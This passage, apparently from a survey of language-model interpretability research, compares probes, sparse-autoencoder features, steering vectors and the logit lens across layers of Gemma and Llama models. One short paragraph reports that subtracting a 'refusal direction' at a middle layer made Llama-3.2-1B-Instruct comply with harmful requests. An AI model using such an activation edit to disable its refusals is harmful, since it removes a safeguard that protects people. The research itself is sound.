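Testing on equal numbers of positive and negative texts also makes the detectors look better than they would where the concept is rare. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.94 means that their averages are 2.2 standard deviations apart. A threshold that catches 80% of the texts with the concept then also flags about 9% of the others. If 1% of all texts contain the concept, only about 8% of the flagged texts contain it. Wu and colleagues also tested the methods with 3,600 more negatives per concept, which lowered the share of positives to about 1%. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same, although LAT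 and PCA did much worse.

The choice of concepts also limits the conclusions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions of SAE features tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract ideas. If a concept is close to a list of words, a linear direction can detect it as long as the activations preserve little more than which words the text contains, which they must do for the model to process text at all. The detection score is not evidence that the model uses the concept in its computation, for example to choose its next word.

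### Raw activations or SAE features?

The 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues avoid some of these problems because many of them contain text that people wrote for other purposes. One task is to tell whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page, and another is whether one sentence follows logically from another. Most test sets are also much larger than AxBench's, with 1,945 examples on average.

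Kantamneni and colleagues mainly tested whether SAE features make better inputs for a probe than raw activations. In theory they could, because a probe that starts from meaningful features has less to learn. The researchers selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic probe on them. This probe combines several directions, and it isn't a linear function of the raw activation because each feature is zero below a threshold.

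The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help a hypothetical practitioner who tries several methods on each dataset and keeps the one with the best validation score. The practitioner starts with five methods on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The researchers then added SAE probes to the list and checked whether the score on the test data improved. They ran the main experiments on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where the ordinary probes worked best, and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

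With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Having more methods to choose from can lower the test score because a method sometimes scores best on the validation data by luck.

Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in three ways:

- They trained on as few as 2 examples and went up to 1,024 in 20 steps.
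- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label. The validation labels were then unreliable as well, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any setting, even though a practitioner picked them for up to 40 datasets when data were scarce or unbalanced. They also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts.

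Delisle and Tan reached a similar result with SAEs they trained themselves. They used four standard tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of Amazon reviews, the topic of news articles (four classes) and the emotion in short messages (six classes). Their probes used middle-layer activations averaged over up to 64 tokens. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four tasks, for which guessing would give about 35% if all classes were equally common.

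| Model | 1 SAE feature | 20 SAE features | 100 SAE features | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2% | 79.4% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.2% | 80.5% | 83.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| GPT-2 | 59.1% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 80.0% |

The scores in the first column are low partly because one number can hardly separate four topics or six emotions. But even 100 features fall 2–3 points short of the full activation in the Gemma and Llama models. A random set of 20 features gets only 46–48% in these models, so the selected features carry relevant information. The dominant axis that distorts PCA is almost useless here. It gives 38–40% on its own, and removing it from the full activation barely changes the accuracy.

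GPT-2 is much older and smaller, but its probe is only about 6 points behind. Gemma-2-9B has no clear advantage over Gemma-2-2B either. These tasks evidently require little of what the newer or larger models have learned.

The weaker SAE results do not show that the concepts are nonlinear, because an SAE can score poorly even when the concepts are linear. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations built by summing directions from a known set of 16,384 in a 768-dimensional space. Some directions depended on others, the way "golden retriever" implies "dog". Every feature was linear by construction, yet none of the SAE designs they tested recovered the features perfectly, and the features the SAEs learned made poor classifiers.

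*Position* (2025) notes that AxBench and the 113 datasets both begin with concepts someone has already named, so they don't test whether a method can find new ones. An ordinary probe needs labels for a concept, whereas an SAE can find concepts nobody thought to look for. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a tool for exploration, but it doesn't change the result for known concepts.

### Non-linear probes and several layers at once

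If a concept has a more complicated shape than a direction, a non-linear probe should detect it better than a linear one. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compares the two on mathematical misconceptions, using models that include Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It scores them by F1, which combines the share of positives a probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. On a dataset of 565 examples, a two-layer neural network scored lower than a linear probe in 11 of 12 combinations of model and condition, and 0.012 higher in the other.

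However, a network with many weights easily overfits 565 examples. On a second, much larger dataset, the network scored 0.02–0.03 higher in Gemma-2-2B. Some non-linear structure may therefore show up only with more data, though the gain is small.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, tried to improve detection further by combining non-linear predictors from all layers. Their method is called a recursive feature machine (RFM). At each layer, it predicts the label of an activation from its similarity to the training examples, where the similarity of x and z is

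K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

L is a constant that sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards the distance, and at first they all count equally. After fitting the predictor, the method computes the predictor's gradient at each training example, which is the direction in which a small change would affect the prediction most. It multiplies each gradient by its transpose and averages the results to get a new M. The method then fits the predictor again, with differences along influential directions counting more.

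After a few rounds, the top eigenvectors of M serve as concept directions for that layer. They are ordinary vectors, although they come from a non-linear predictor. To build the detector, the method takes the dot product of each layer's activation with that layer's directions, joins the results from all layers into one list and trains a final predictor on it.

Beaglehole and colleagues also ran the same procedure with linear regression at both stages. That version is still a linear probe, but it uses all layers at once. The table compares F1 scores for detecting harmful requests to AI agents (AgentHarm), toxic messages (ToxicChat) and untruthful answers (TruthGen).

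| Dataset | Model | Linear, best single layer | Linear, all layers | Best version with RFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.783 | 0.798 | 0.815 |
| AgentHarm | Gemma-2-9B | 0.684 | 0.725 | 0.788 |
| ToxicChat | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.729 |
| ToxicChat | Gemma-2-9B | 0.672 | 0.710 | 0.705 |
| TruthGen | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.884 | 0.890 |
| TruthGen | Gemma-2-9B | 0.871 | 0.885 | 0.888 |

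Combining layers helped in five of the six rows, and adding RFM also helped in five. The last column exaggerates RFM's advantage because it shows the best of four RFM versions, while each linear column shows only one version. For truthfulness, all the methods are within 0.02 of one another.

The results for hallucinations were similar. On HaluEval, a benchmark of true and made-up answers, the best RFM version on Llama-3.1-8B reached an accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 92.9% for linear regression on all layers and 92.8% for a logistic probe on one layer. GPT-4o reached only 65.2% when asked directly. This comparison favours the probes, though, because they had trained on about 12,000 labelled examples from the same benchmark and could learn patterns specific to it.

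For most of these concepts, a non-linear method improves on a linear one by a few points at most. The largest gain in the table is 0.063 over the all-layer linear version, for harmful requests in Gemma.

### Steering scores on the same benchmark

AxBench also tests whether the methods can make Gemma write about a concept. Wu and colleagues gave the model 10 general instructions per concept while steering it, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

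score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half. They also compared finetuning methods, including LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights, and LoReFT, which trains a more flexible change to the activations than adding one vector.

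| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full finetuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
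| SAE feature chosen by description | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature chosen by labels | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Logistic probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Prompting the model to include the concept was the best steering method on average, and was far ahead of every other method on the 9B model. The steering ranking has little to do with the detection scores. PCA, the weakest detector in the first table, steered slightly better than the logistic probe.

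Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison was unfair to SAEs. In their experiments on layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, SAE features for several groups of concepts steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, and therefore much better than the difference in means had. They still steered less well than prompting. The study covers only steering, so it doesn't change the detection results.

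Jørgensen and Hansen changed several things at once. For concepts, they used tags such as "baseball" that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had given their posts. They measured the share of each post's tokens on which each feature was active, then checked how well this share predicted each tag. They discarded features with little effect on the output and tags with fewer than 50 posts, then kept the 50 best feature-tag matches. While steering, they held the feature at a set strength instead of adding a multiple of its direction.

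They also chose the strength separately for each feature, using 20 instructions. They say AxBench instead used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say they chose AxBench's strengths separately for each concept. The choice of strength therefore probably explains less of the improvement than the new labels do.

In one successful example, a model with a raised "alcohol" feature was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The answer scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. With a raised "China" feature, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer scored 0 for the instruction and therefore 0 overall.

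AxBench starts from a concept and tests how well each method can produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start from the features and keep those that match some tag particularly well. Their result therefore shows that some SAE features have the effect their labels suggest, but not that an SAE has a good feature for any given concept. Their tags were also easier than AxBench's concepts, since prompting scored higher with them too. But easier tags can't fully explain the SAEs' higher scores, because the gap between SAEs and prompting in the concept ratings almost closed. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the Llama Scope SAEs.

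A direction that detects a concept well need not steer a model well. Beaglehole and colleagues got Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to translate by adding directions that separate English from Chinese at every layer. They point out that this was not an obvious result, because the two languages use different characters and are trivial to tell apart. All the methods they compared worked about equally well for human languages. For translating Python into JavaScript, directions from linear and logistic regression worked better than the difference in means, the opposite of the order in AxBench. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues steered one layer at a time and asked for a topic rather than a translation, so the best way to compute a steering direction may depend on the task and on how many layers one changes.

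## In which layers can a concept be read, and in which does its direction affect the output?

Probes can read many concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3 within the first third of the layers. Steering the model towards a different next word often works only in the last quarter, although steering the topic of a longer text also works in earlier layers. The prompt and the choice of token can move these boundaries by many layers.

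### How to make a layer curve

To make a layer curve, researchers run a set of texts through the model, keep the activation of one token at every layer, and train a separate probe for each layer. They then plot the probes' scores on held-out texts against the layer number. Because each layer gets its own probe, a flat curve shows only that every layer has some direction that separates the classes, and that direction may differ between layers.

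The curve needs a baseline because the embedding table already contains a lot of information about words. For example, a probe that predicts whether an object is edible from the last token of "An apple" may succeed from the embeddings alone, because names of fruits have similar embeddings. Only the rise above the embedding score comes from the layers.

This baseline always performs at chance if the probe reads the same token in every text, like the full stop in the soup example. A probe on the average embedding of all the words in the text is a fairer baseline in that case.

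For some concepts, such as whether a statement is true, even that baseline can't work. A linear probe on averaged embeddings gives each word a fixed score and adds up the scores. Swapping the countries in the true statements "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Lodz is in Poland" makes two false statements that contain the same words overall. The true pair and the false pair therefore have equal total scores, so the probe can't score both true statements above both false ones. If a probe succeeds at a later layer, the model must have combined the city with the country.

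### Curves for Gemma and LLaMA-3

*Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained logistic probes on nine datasets in several model families. The Gemma models are the first-generation 2B and 7B, and the LLaMA models are LLaMA-2. The table shows the AUROC for seven of the datasets at six depths of Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers.

| Task | First layer | 25% | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
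|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in tweets | 0.817 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (STSA) | 0.737 | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 0.793 | 0.953 | 0.968 | 0.972 | 0.963 | 0.932 |
| True or false: locations of cities | 0.444 | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| True or false: varied facts (Counterfact) | 0.506 | 0.773 | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.867 | 0.808 |
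| Questions that need several facts (StrategyQA) | 0.565 | 0.653 | 0.716 | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.666 |
| Is the coin still heads up after these flips? | 0.712 | 0.654 | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.818 | 0.602 |

The first layer's score roughly shows how much shallow information about words helps the probe, although it is not a pure embedding baseline because the layer includes a round of attention. This information helps a great deal with hate speech, where the remaining 27 layers add only 0.084. It doesn't help with the locations of cities, as expected from the argument about swapped countries, yet the probe is almost perfect a quarter of the way through the model. The coin-flip row is the least certain because the dataset has only 500 questions, and only about 100 of them were used for testing.

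Jin and colleagues conclude that simple concepts emerge in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers, but their measure of difficulty only partly fits this. For this measure, they had three chat models, including LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, do the tasks. Average accuracy was 66% for sarcasm and 70% for StrategyQA, so sarcasm was slightly harder for these models. Yet at a quarter of Gemma-7B's depth, the probe scores 0.953 for sarcasm and 0.653 for StrategyQA. How much the wording reveals the answer seems to matter at least as much as how hard the task is.

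Concreteness, which distinguishes words like "hammer" from "justice", also becomes readable early. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) reports probe accuracy by layer for instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models and Alibaba's Qwen3, with labels based on human ratings. Probes could separate the most concrete items from the most abstract in shallow layers. Finer distinctions were harder, especially among abstract items. Accuracy rose quickly in the early layers, peaked in the middle and declined towards the end.

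Informal experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, point to a similar order. Classifiers worked best at layers 2–7 for predicting an object's properties from two-word texts such as "An apple", at layers 8–12 for predicting relations between two objects, and at layers 10–15 for distinguishing valid analogies between two pairs of objects from scrambled ones. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, however, performance on both relations and analogies peaked twice, around layers 12–16 and 25–33, so larger models may not build up meaning steadily from layer to layer.

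### The prompt can move the curve

Some earlier studies found that language models represent emotions in early layers, while others found them in the middle layers. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) suspected that the studies disagreed because of their prompts. They trained logistic probes at the last token of the prompt to distinguish six emotions, and varied the instructions while keeping the texts the same. The table gives the accuracy at six of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, numbered from 0.

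| Texts and prompt | 0 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 25 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, no instruction | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Tweets, "identify the emotion" | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Tweets, longer version of the instruction | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Tweets, instruction with worked examples | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Scenarios written by a language model, no instruction | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

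With no instruction, the curve for tweets is highest at layers 3–7, which would suggest that emotion is represented early. When the model is instructed to identify the emotion, the curve for the same tweets climbs until layer 25. Maheswaran and Desarkar explain that the model keeps and strengthens the emotion when predicting the next word requires it, and that other information otherwise replaces it.

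That explanation doesn't account for the table's results for the longer instruction. Maheswaran and Desarkar wrote this instruction to match the length of the prompt with examples. It asks for the same thing as the short one, but its curve looks like the one for no instruction. They use this to show that length alone doesn't produce the advantage of worked examples. It also shows that asking for the emotion isn't always enough to make it readable at the last token.

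The bottom row shows the effect of the texts. A language model wrote each of these scenarios to evoke one particular emotion, and a probe reaches 0.89 by layer 3 without any instruction. The curves for Gemma-2B also rose in later layers when Jin and colleagues put a meaningless string such as "aaa" in front of film reviews and headlines.

Reports of a single "best layer" need some care because many of the probe curves are nearly flat across the upper half of the layers, so tiny differences in accuracy can decide which layer comes first. The best layers also differed between types of text when Maheswaran and Desarkar computed a direction for each emotion with a method based on principal components. In Gemma-2-9B, these directions worked best at layers 22–29 for the written scenarios and at layers 29–36 for tweets.

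### Token position is part of the location

A curve for the last token leaves out what the model computes at the other tokens. In "An apple is on the table.", information about fruit may be present at "apple" from the start but reach the full stop several layers later, and the curve for the full stop would show only the later layer. For a text of 100 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B has 3,200 combinations of layer and token, and the usual curve covers 32 of them.

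In the informal Llama-3.2-3B experiments, the last token still carried some information about the objects when about 100 words of filler followed them. The classifiers were less accurate, though, and worked best in later layers. Accuracy can therefore peak in a late layer because a simple property came from far back in the text, not because the property is abstract.

Token position also affects interventions. Maheswaran and Desarkar considered replacing the last token's activation with one from another text, to see whether the model would name a different emotion. They judged this unsuitable for prompts without an instruction, because the last token in such prompts may not contain the emotion. With worked examples in the prompt, replacement often succeeded in the later layers of the residual stream. Replacing only the attention or MLP outputs rarely worked, even over five consecutive layers.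 The emotion therefore seems to build up over many components, so a curve for any one of them would show little of it.

### Reading activations with the model's own output matrix

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an earlier activation, skipping the remaining layers, and shows which token scores highest. It needs no training. Unlike a trained probe, whose direction is learned, it finds only information already in the form the model uses to choose its next token.

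In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens to predict where steering would work. The main experiments cover five families of prompts whose correct answers are single tokens. At each layer of Gemma-2-2B, Billa measured the share of prompts for which the lens ranked the correct token first among about 256,000. For comparison, Billa trained a small neural network to correct the activation before the unembedding matrix was applied.

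The steering direction was the difference in mean activations between prompts with one chosen answer, such as "Spanish" for geography, and all the others. Billa added this direction to the activations for the other prompts and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose. In the table, layers run from 0 to 25, and the last column gives the largest rise at any layer.

| Family and example | Model's own accuracy | Lens passes 10% at layer | Best lens accuracy (layer) | Best accuracy with the network | Largest rise from steering |
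|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence: "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," | 77.8% | 19 | 71.1% (24) | 95.4% | 0.350 |
| Arithmetic: "2 + 5 =" | 65.7% | 21 | 68.6% (23) | 90.4% | 0.130 |
| Word forms: "The opposite of hot is" | 62.3% | 18 | 51.2% (24) | 64.7% | 0.244 |
| Analogy: "hot is to cold as big is to" | 71.6% | 17 | 45.1% (24) | 62.9% | 0.149 |
| Geography: "Paris is the capital of" | 60.1% | 22 | 28.0% (25) | 100% | 0.084 |

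The lens accuracy is zero up to layer 15 in every family and rises steeply from about layer 18. Steering follows the same pattern. At layer 13, the middle of the model, it raises the probability of the target by 0.006 for arithmetic and by 0.000 for the other four families. The effects at later layers are less certain, because the paper gives both 0.350 and 0.157 for sequences at layer 24. Some of the directions are also based on very little data, such as the one for analogies, which uses three prompts with the target answer.

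In Llama-3.1-8B, the lens again reads nothing in roughly the first three quarters of the layers. Its accuracy peaks within layers 25–31, at 99.5% for arithmetic, 82.0% for sequences, 71.5% for word forms, 68.0% for geography and 41.5% for analogies. Billa had enough target prompts to test steering in three of these families, and the steering effect correlated with lens accuracy across layers (rank correlation 0.85 to 0.93).

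The figures for Gemma's final layer are doubtful. After the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own output step, so its accuracy should equal the model's, but for geography the lens scores 28.0% and the model 60.1%. A difference between the measurement and the model's actual output step is a more likely cause of the poor final-layer scores than a different kind of representation, which is Billa's explanation. This casts doubt on the finding that accuracy peaks just before the last layer, but not on the steep rise from about layer 18.

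### Which concepts can be steered?

The five families are hard to compare because they differ in the number of possible answers and the form of the prompts. Billa therefore built 25 more families, each with two possible answers, about the same number of prompts for each answer, and consistent wording. One is about whether a place is in Europe or Asia, and another is about whether a number is even or odd. For each family, Billa compared the highest lens accuracy at any layer with the largest steering effect at any layer.

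The rank correlation between lens accuracy and steering effect was 0.86 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.91 in Llama-3.1-8B, and between these values in the three other models. In Gemma, the continent family had a lens accuracy of 41.1% and a steering effect of 0.198. Both were zero for "ancient" and "modern".

Part of this correlation comes from families that score zero on both measures. If the correct word never comes close to the top, the lens scores zero, and a modest push can't make the word likely either. Among the 12 families in Gemma with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation falls to 0.52, which could be chance with so few families. Among the 14 such families in Llama, it is still 0.84. In both models, the lens is therefore good at identifying families where the push will fail, but there is good evidence only in Llama that it ranks the remaining families by how well the push works.

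Even and odd numbers are an exception. Their lens accuracy in Gemma is 26.5%, but steering has an effect of only 0.006. When Billa applied the unembedding matrix to the steering direction, the target word ranked below 13,000th, compared with third for the continent family. A direction can therefore separate two groups of prompts without pointing towards the target word.

The lens has less of an advantage over other measures for choosing a layer. Billa also measured how strongly small random changes at each layer of Gemma affected the final logits. In three of the five original families, this sensitivity to noise correlated more strongly with steering, in absolute value, than lens accuracy did (−0.99 versus 0.72 for arithmetic). Much of the correlation between lens accuracy and steering across layers may reflect depth. With depth held constant, it falls to 0.51 over all families and layers,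 and for geography alone it is no longer statistically significant.

### From London to Paris

In one example, Billa uses 20 prompts with the answer "Paris" and 20 with the answer "London". Adding the difference between their average activations at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B leaves the completions unchanged. Adding it at layer 22, where the lens accuracy peaks at 20%, makes the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The model also completes "The British government is based in" with Paris, and adds that the French government is based there.

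At layer 22, only three layers remain before the output, so the difference between activations that lead to "Paris" and activations that lead to "London" is probably close to the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. Adding this difference raises the score of "Paris" relative to "London" almost directly, as in the "king" and "queen" formula for the last layer. The experiment shows that the direction controls the output, but it is weak evidence that the model represents the location of Big Ben at layer 22.

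### Is the early information nonlinear?

The correcting network recovers many answers at much earlier layers than the lens does. For sequences, its accuracy is above 50% at layer 1 and 91% at layer 5. Billa concludes that the early layers encode the answer nonlinearly and that this is why steering with a difference in means fails there.

However, the paper also reports a linear probe that is more than 93% accurate at every layer, including layer 0, for all five families. If that score is meaningful, the early information is linear but lies along directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't read. The tuned lens, which works like the logit lens but first applies a trained linear map with an offset, also raised the accuracy for geography at layer 22 from 26.0% to 69.8% and made answers readable two to five layers earlier. At least part of the gap is therefore not due to nonlinearity.

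The 93% is also weak evidence, because Billa does not say which classes the probe separated. If they were the same groups as in the steering experiment, they were very unequal in size. For sequences, 10 prompts had the target answer and 423 did not, so always guessing "no" would be right 97.7% of the time, compared with 88% for arithmetic and over 99% for analogies.

The network's score is also hard to interpret because it reaches 100% for geography, while the model itself answers only 60.1% of these prompts correctly. The network may be extracting answers that the model encodes but doesn't output, or it may have learned from its training examples which words go with which answers. A fair test of nonlinearity would compare the network with a linear map trained on the same examples. Without that comparison, it is safer to describe the early layers as "not aligned with the output" than as "nonlinear".

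But poor alignment alone can't explain why early steering fails. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation at layer 10 is +3 for Europe and −3 for Asia, while the unembedding vectors of the two words differ only in the second coordinate. The lens then shows no difference at layer 10. If a later layer copies the first coordinate into the second, though, changing the first at layer 10 will change the answer. Early steering should therefore work whenever later layers pass on the added change.

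There are several possible reasons why it didn't. The model may have brought the answer to the last token from other tokens at a later layer and overridden the change. The direction may also have captured something else. The prompts with the answer "Spanish" all ask about languages, while most of the other geography prompts ask about capitals or continents, so their difference in means partly reflects the type of question. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right.

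### Single words and longer texts

Billa's measure counts a success only when the correct answer is a single token that the lens ranks above every other token in the vocabulary. Accuracy can therefore be zero even when the lens output contains information about the concept, for example if "Europe" ranks above "Asia" for every European city but "the" always ranks first.

The measure may also be too narrow for concepts that affect a whole text. In Billa's data for Gemma-2-2B, the pair "positive" and "negative" has a lens accuracy of 13.1% and a steering effect of 0.019. However, Sadeghi and Becker steered sentiment in Gemma-3-12B-it and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AxBench, Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B towards a topic at layer 10, far below the layers where Billa's lens can detect anything.

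Refusal also fits this pattern. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, Billa found strong steering effects from layer 8 onwards. Subtracting the refusal direction at layer 13 made the model comply with harmful requests, while subtracting it at layer 0 changed nothing.

A likely reason for the difference is that many different words can express a topic or a refusal. Later layers can turn a general change to the activations into whichever word fits the sentence, and the experimenter can repeat the change at every new token. To replace "London" with "Paris", the change has to produce one specific word at one position.

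### Directions rotate from layer to layer

Since each layer of a curve has its own probe, the curve can stay flat while the direction changes completely. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured this change for 17 concepts, including sentiment, sarcasm and urgency, in 29 models. Each concept had about 250 pairs of passages on the same topic, one with the concept and one without. Henry computed the difference in means at every layer from the last token and scored how well it separated the classes:

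S = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

The numerator is the distance between the class averages, and the denominator measures the spread within the classes. The trace, tr, adds up the variances of all the coordinates. S has one or more peaks across the layers. Henry divided the layers into segments at the low points between peaks and took the cosine between the first and last directions of each segment. A cosine of 1 means no rotation, and 0 means a right angle.

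| Model | Average cosine from start to end of a segment | Average rotation per layer (1 − cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 | 0.343 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.255 | 0.305 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.348 | 0.118 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.372 | 0.172 |
| Average of all 29 models | 0.285 | 0.295 |

A cosine of 0.205 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees. In Llama-3.1-8B, a concept's direction at the start of a segment therefore usually differs greatly from its direction at the end, so researchers shouldn't assume that a vector computed at one layer will work at another.

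A concept's direction can rotate between layers without the model erasing the old direction. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if the class averages differ by (1, 0) at first and later layers add (0, 3) to that difference, the new difference is (1, 3). The cosine between the old and new differences is only 0.32, but the first component is still 1. A late direction can therefore combine contributions from several stages of processing.

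Sampling noise can also look like rotation. To estimate it, Henry split the pairs in half and computed the direction from each half at the layer with the best separation. Across seven models, including Llama-3.2-3B, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.970, so noise explains little of the rotation. Noise may be greater at the start of a segment, where Henry didn't measure it.

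In Gemma-2-2B, the directions computed from the two halves had a cosine similarity of only 0.760 at the same layer, which puts them about 41 degrees apart. The concepts were still easy to detect, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.999 on held-out pairs. Henry attributes the disagreement between the halves to the contrast between paired texts being spread over many more dimensions in Gemma 2 than in other models. Henry estimates that the difference in means needs about 15 times as many pairs in Gemma-2-2B as in GPT-2 to be equally stable. The Gemma rows in the table are therefore unreliable, and so is any comparison of Gemma with Llama based on them.

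The cosines also depend on segment length, because a direction can rotate further over 20 layers than over five. Across the whole collection, longer segments tended to have lower cosines (r = −0.53). A different rule for dividing the layers would therefore change the averages, even for the same models.

Henry also tested whether it is better to take a direction after most of the rotation is over. In 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept, projecting the direction out just after a segment reduced the separation at the final layer more than projecting it out at the segment's peak. But a later intervention leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. Compared with other layers at a similar depth, the layer just after a segment did better in 263 of 493 combinations, about what chance would give. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, because the layer just after a segment did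 better for all 17 concepts in both comparisons. These figures measure how well the classes separate inside the model, not the effect on its output.

### Why do experiments favour the middle layers?

The theorems about linear structure apply to the final layer, but experiments find this structure most clearly in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. In several models, probing and steering for sentiment worked best in the middle layers, and the readability of places and dates levelled off about halfway through. In a 28-layer Qwen model, layer 15 worked best for a group of concepts that included refusal and truthfulness. Researchers have also reported non-linear shapes, such as a spiral for numbers in LLaMA-3-8B, most often in the final layer.

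The theory's limited scope explains part of the puzzle. According to the theory, the model's preference between two next words depends on one direction in the final activation. The theory doesn't cover the sentiment of a review or the date of an event when these don't decide the next word. A middle layer may carry such information for use at later tokens, whereas a token's final-layer activation is used only to choose the next word.

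The emotion curves fit this account, since accuracy for tweets stayed high to the end of the model only with the short instruction. The StrategyQA results also fit. Jin and colleagues ended those prompts with "Let us think step by step", so the next word was not the answer, and the AUROC in Gemma-7B fell from 0.809 to 0.666 in the last third of the model. The coin-flip results may be a counterexample, because the AUROC fell from 0.922 to 0.602 even though the prompts ended by asking for "Yes or No". This result is inconclusive, since the test set was small and a base model may continue such a question with something other than the answer.

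This account explains why linear structure might fade near the last layers, but not why it should arise in the middle ones. The unembedding matrix doesn't read the middle layers directly, and the attention and MLP components that do aren't restricted to one direction per concept. Lee and colleagues mention a proposal that directions are an efficient way for a network to retrieve information, but describe it as largely speculative.

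## How are categories such as animal, mammal and dog arranged in the output layer?

In the output layers of Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, the vector for a narrow category is roughly the vector for the broader category plus a second vector at right angles to it. For example, the mammal vector is roughly the animal vector plus a second vector, and the dog vector is roughly the mammal vector plus another. The right angles appear only after a change of coordinates. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) derived this arrangement from a definition of what a concept vector should do, then looked for it in hundreds of categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy.

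### Training does not fix the angles

Training adjusts a model's next-token probabilities, which depend only on the dot products between activations and unembedding vectors. Suppose the final activation is (2, 1), the unembedding vector of "cat" is (1, 1) and that of "dog" is (1, −1). The logits are 3 and 1, and the two word vectors are at right angles. If we double the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halve the first coordinate of every activation, the activation becomes (1, 1) and the word vectors become (2, 1) and (2, −1). The logits are still 3 and 1, but the angle between the word vectors is now 53 degrees.

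The same holds for any invertible matrix A and any constant vector c. Let γ(y) be the unembedding vector of token y and λ(x) the final activation for the context x, and define

g(y) = A(γ(y) − c) and ℓ(x) = A^(−T) λ(x)

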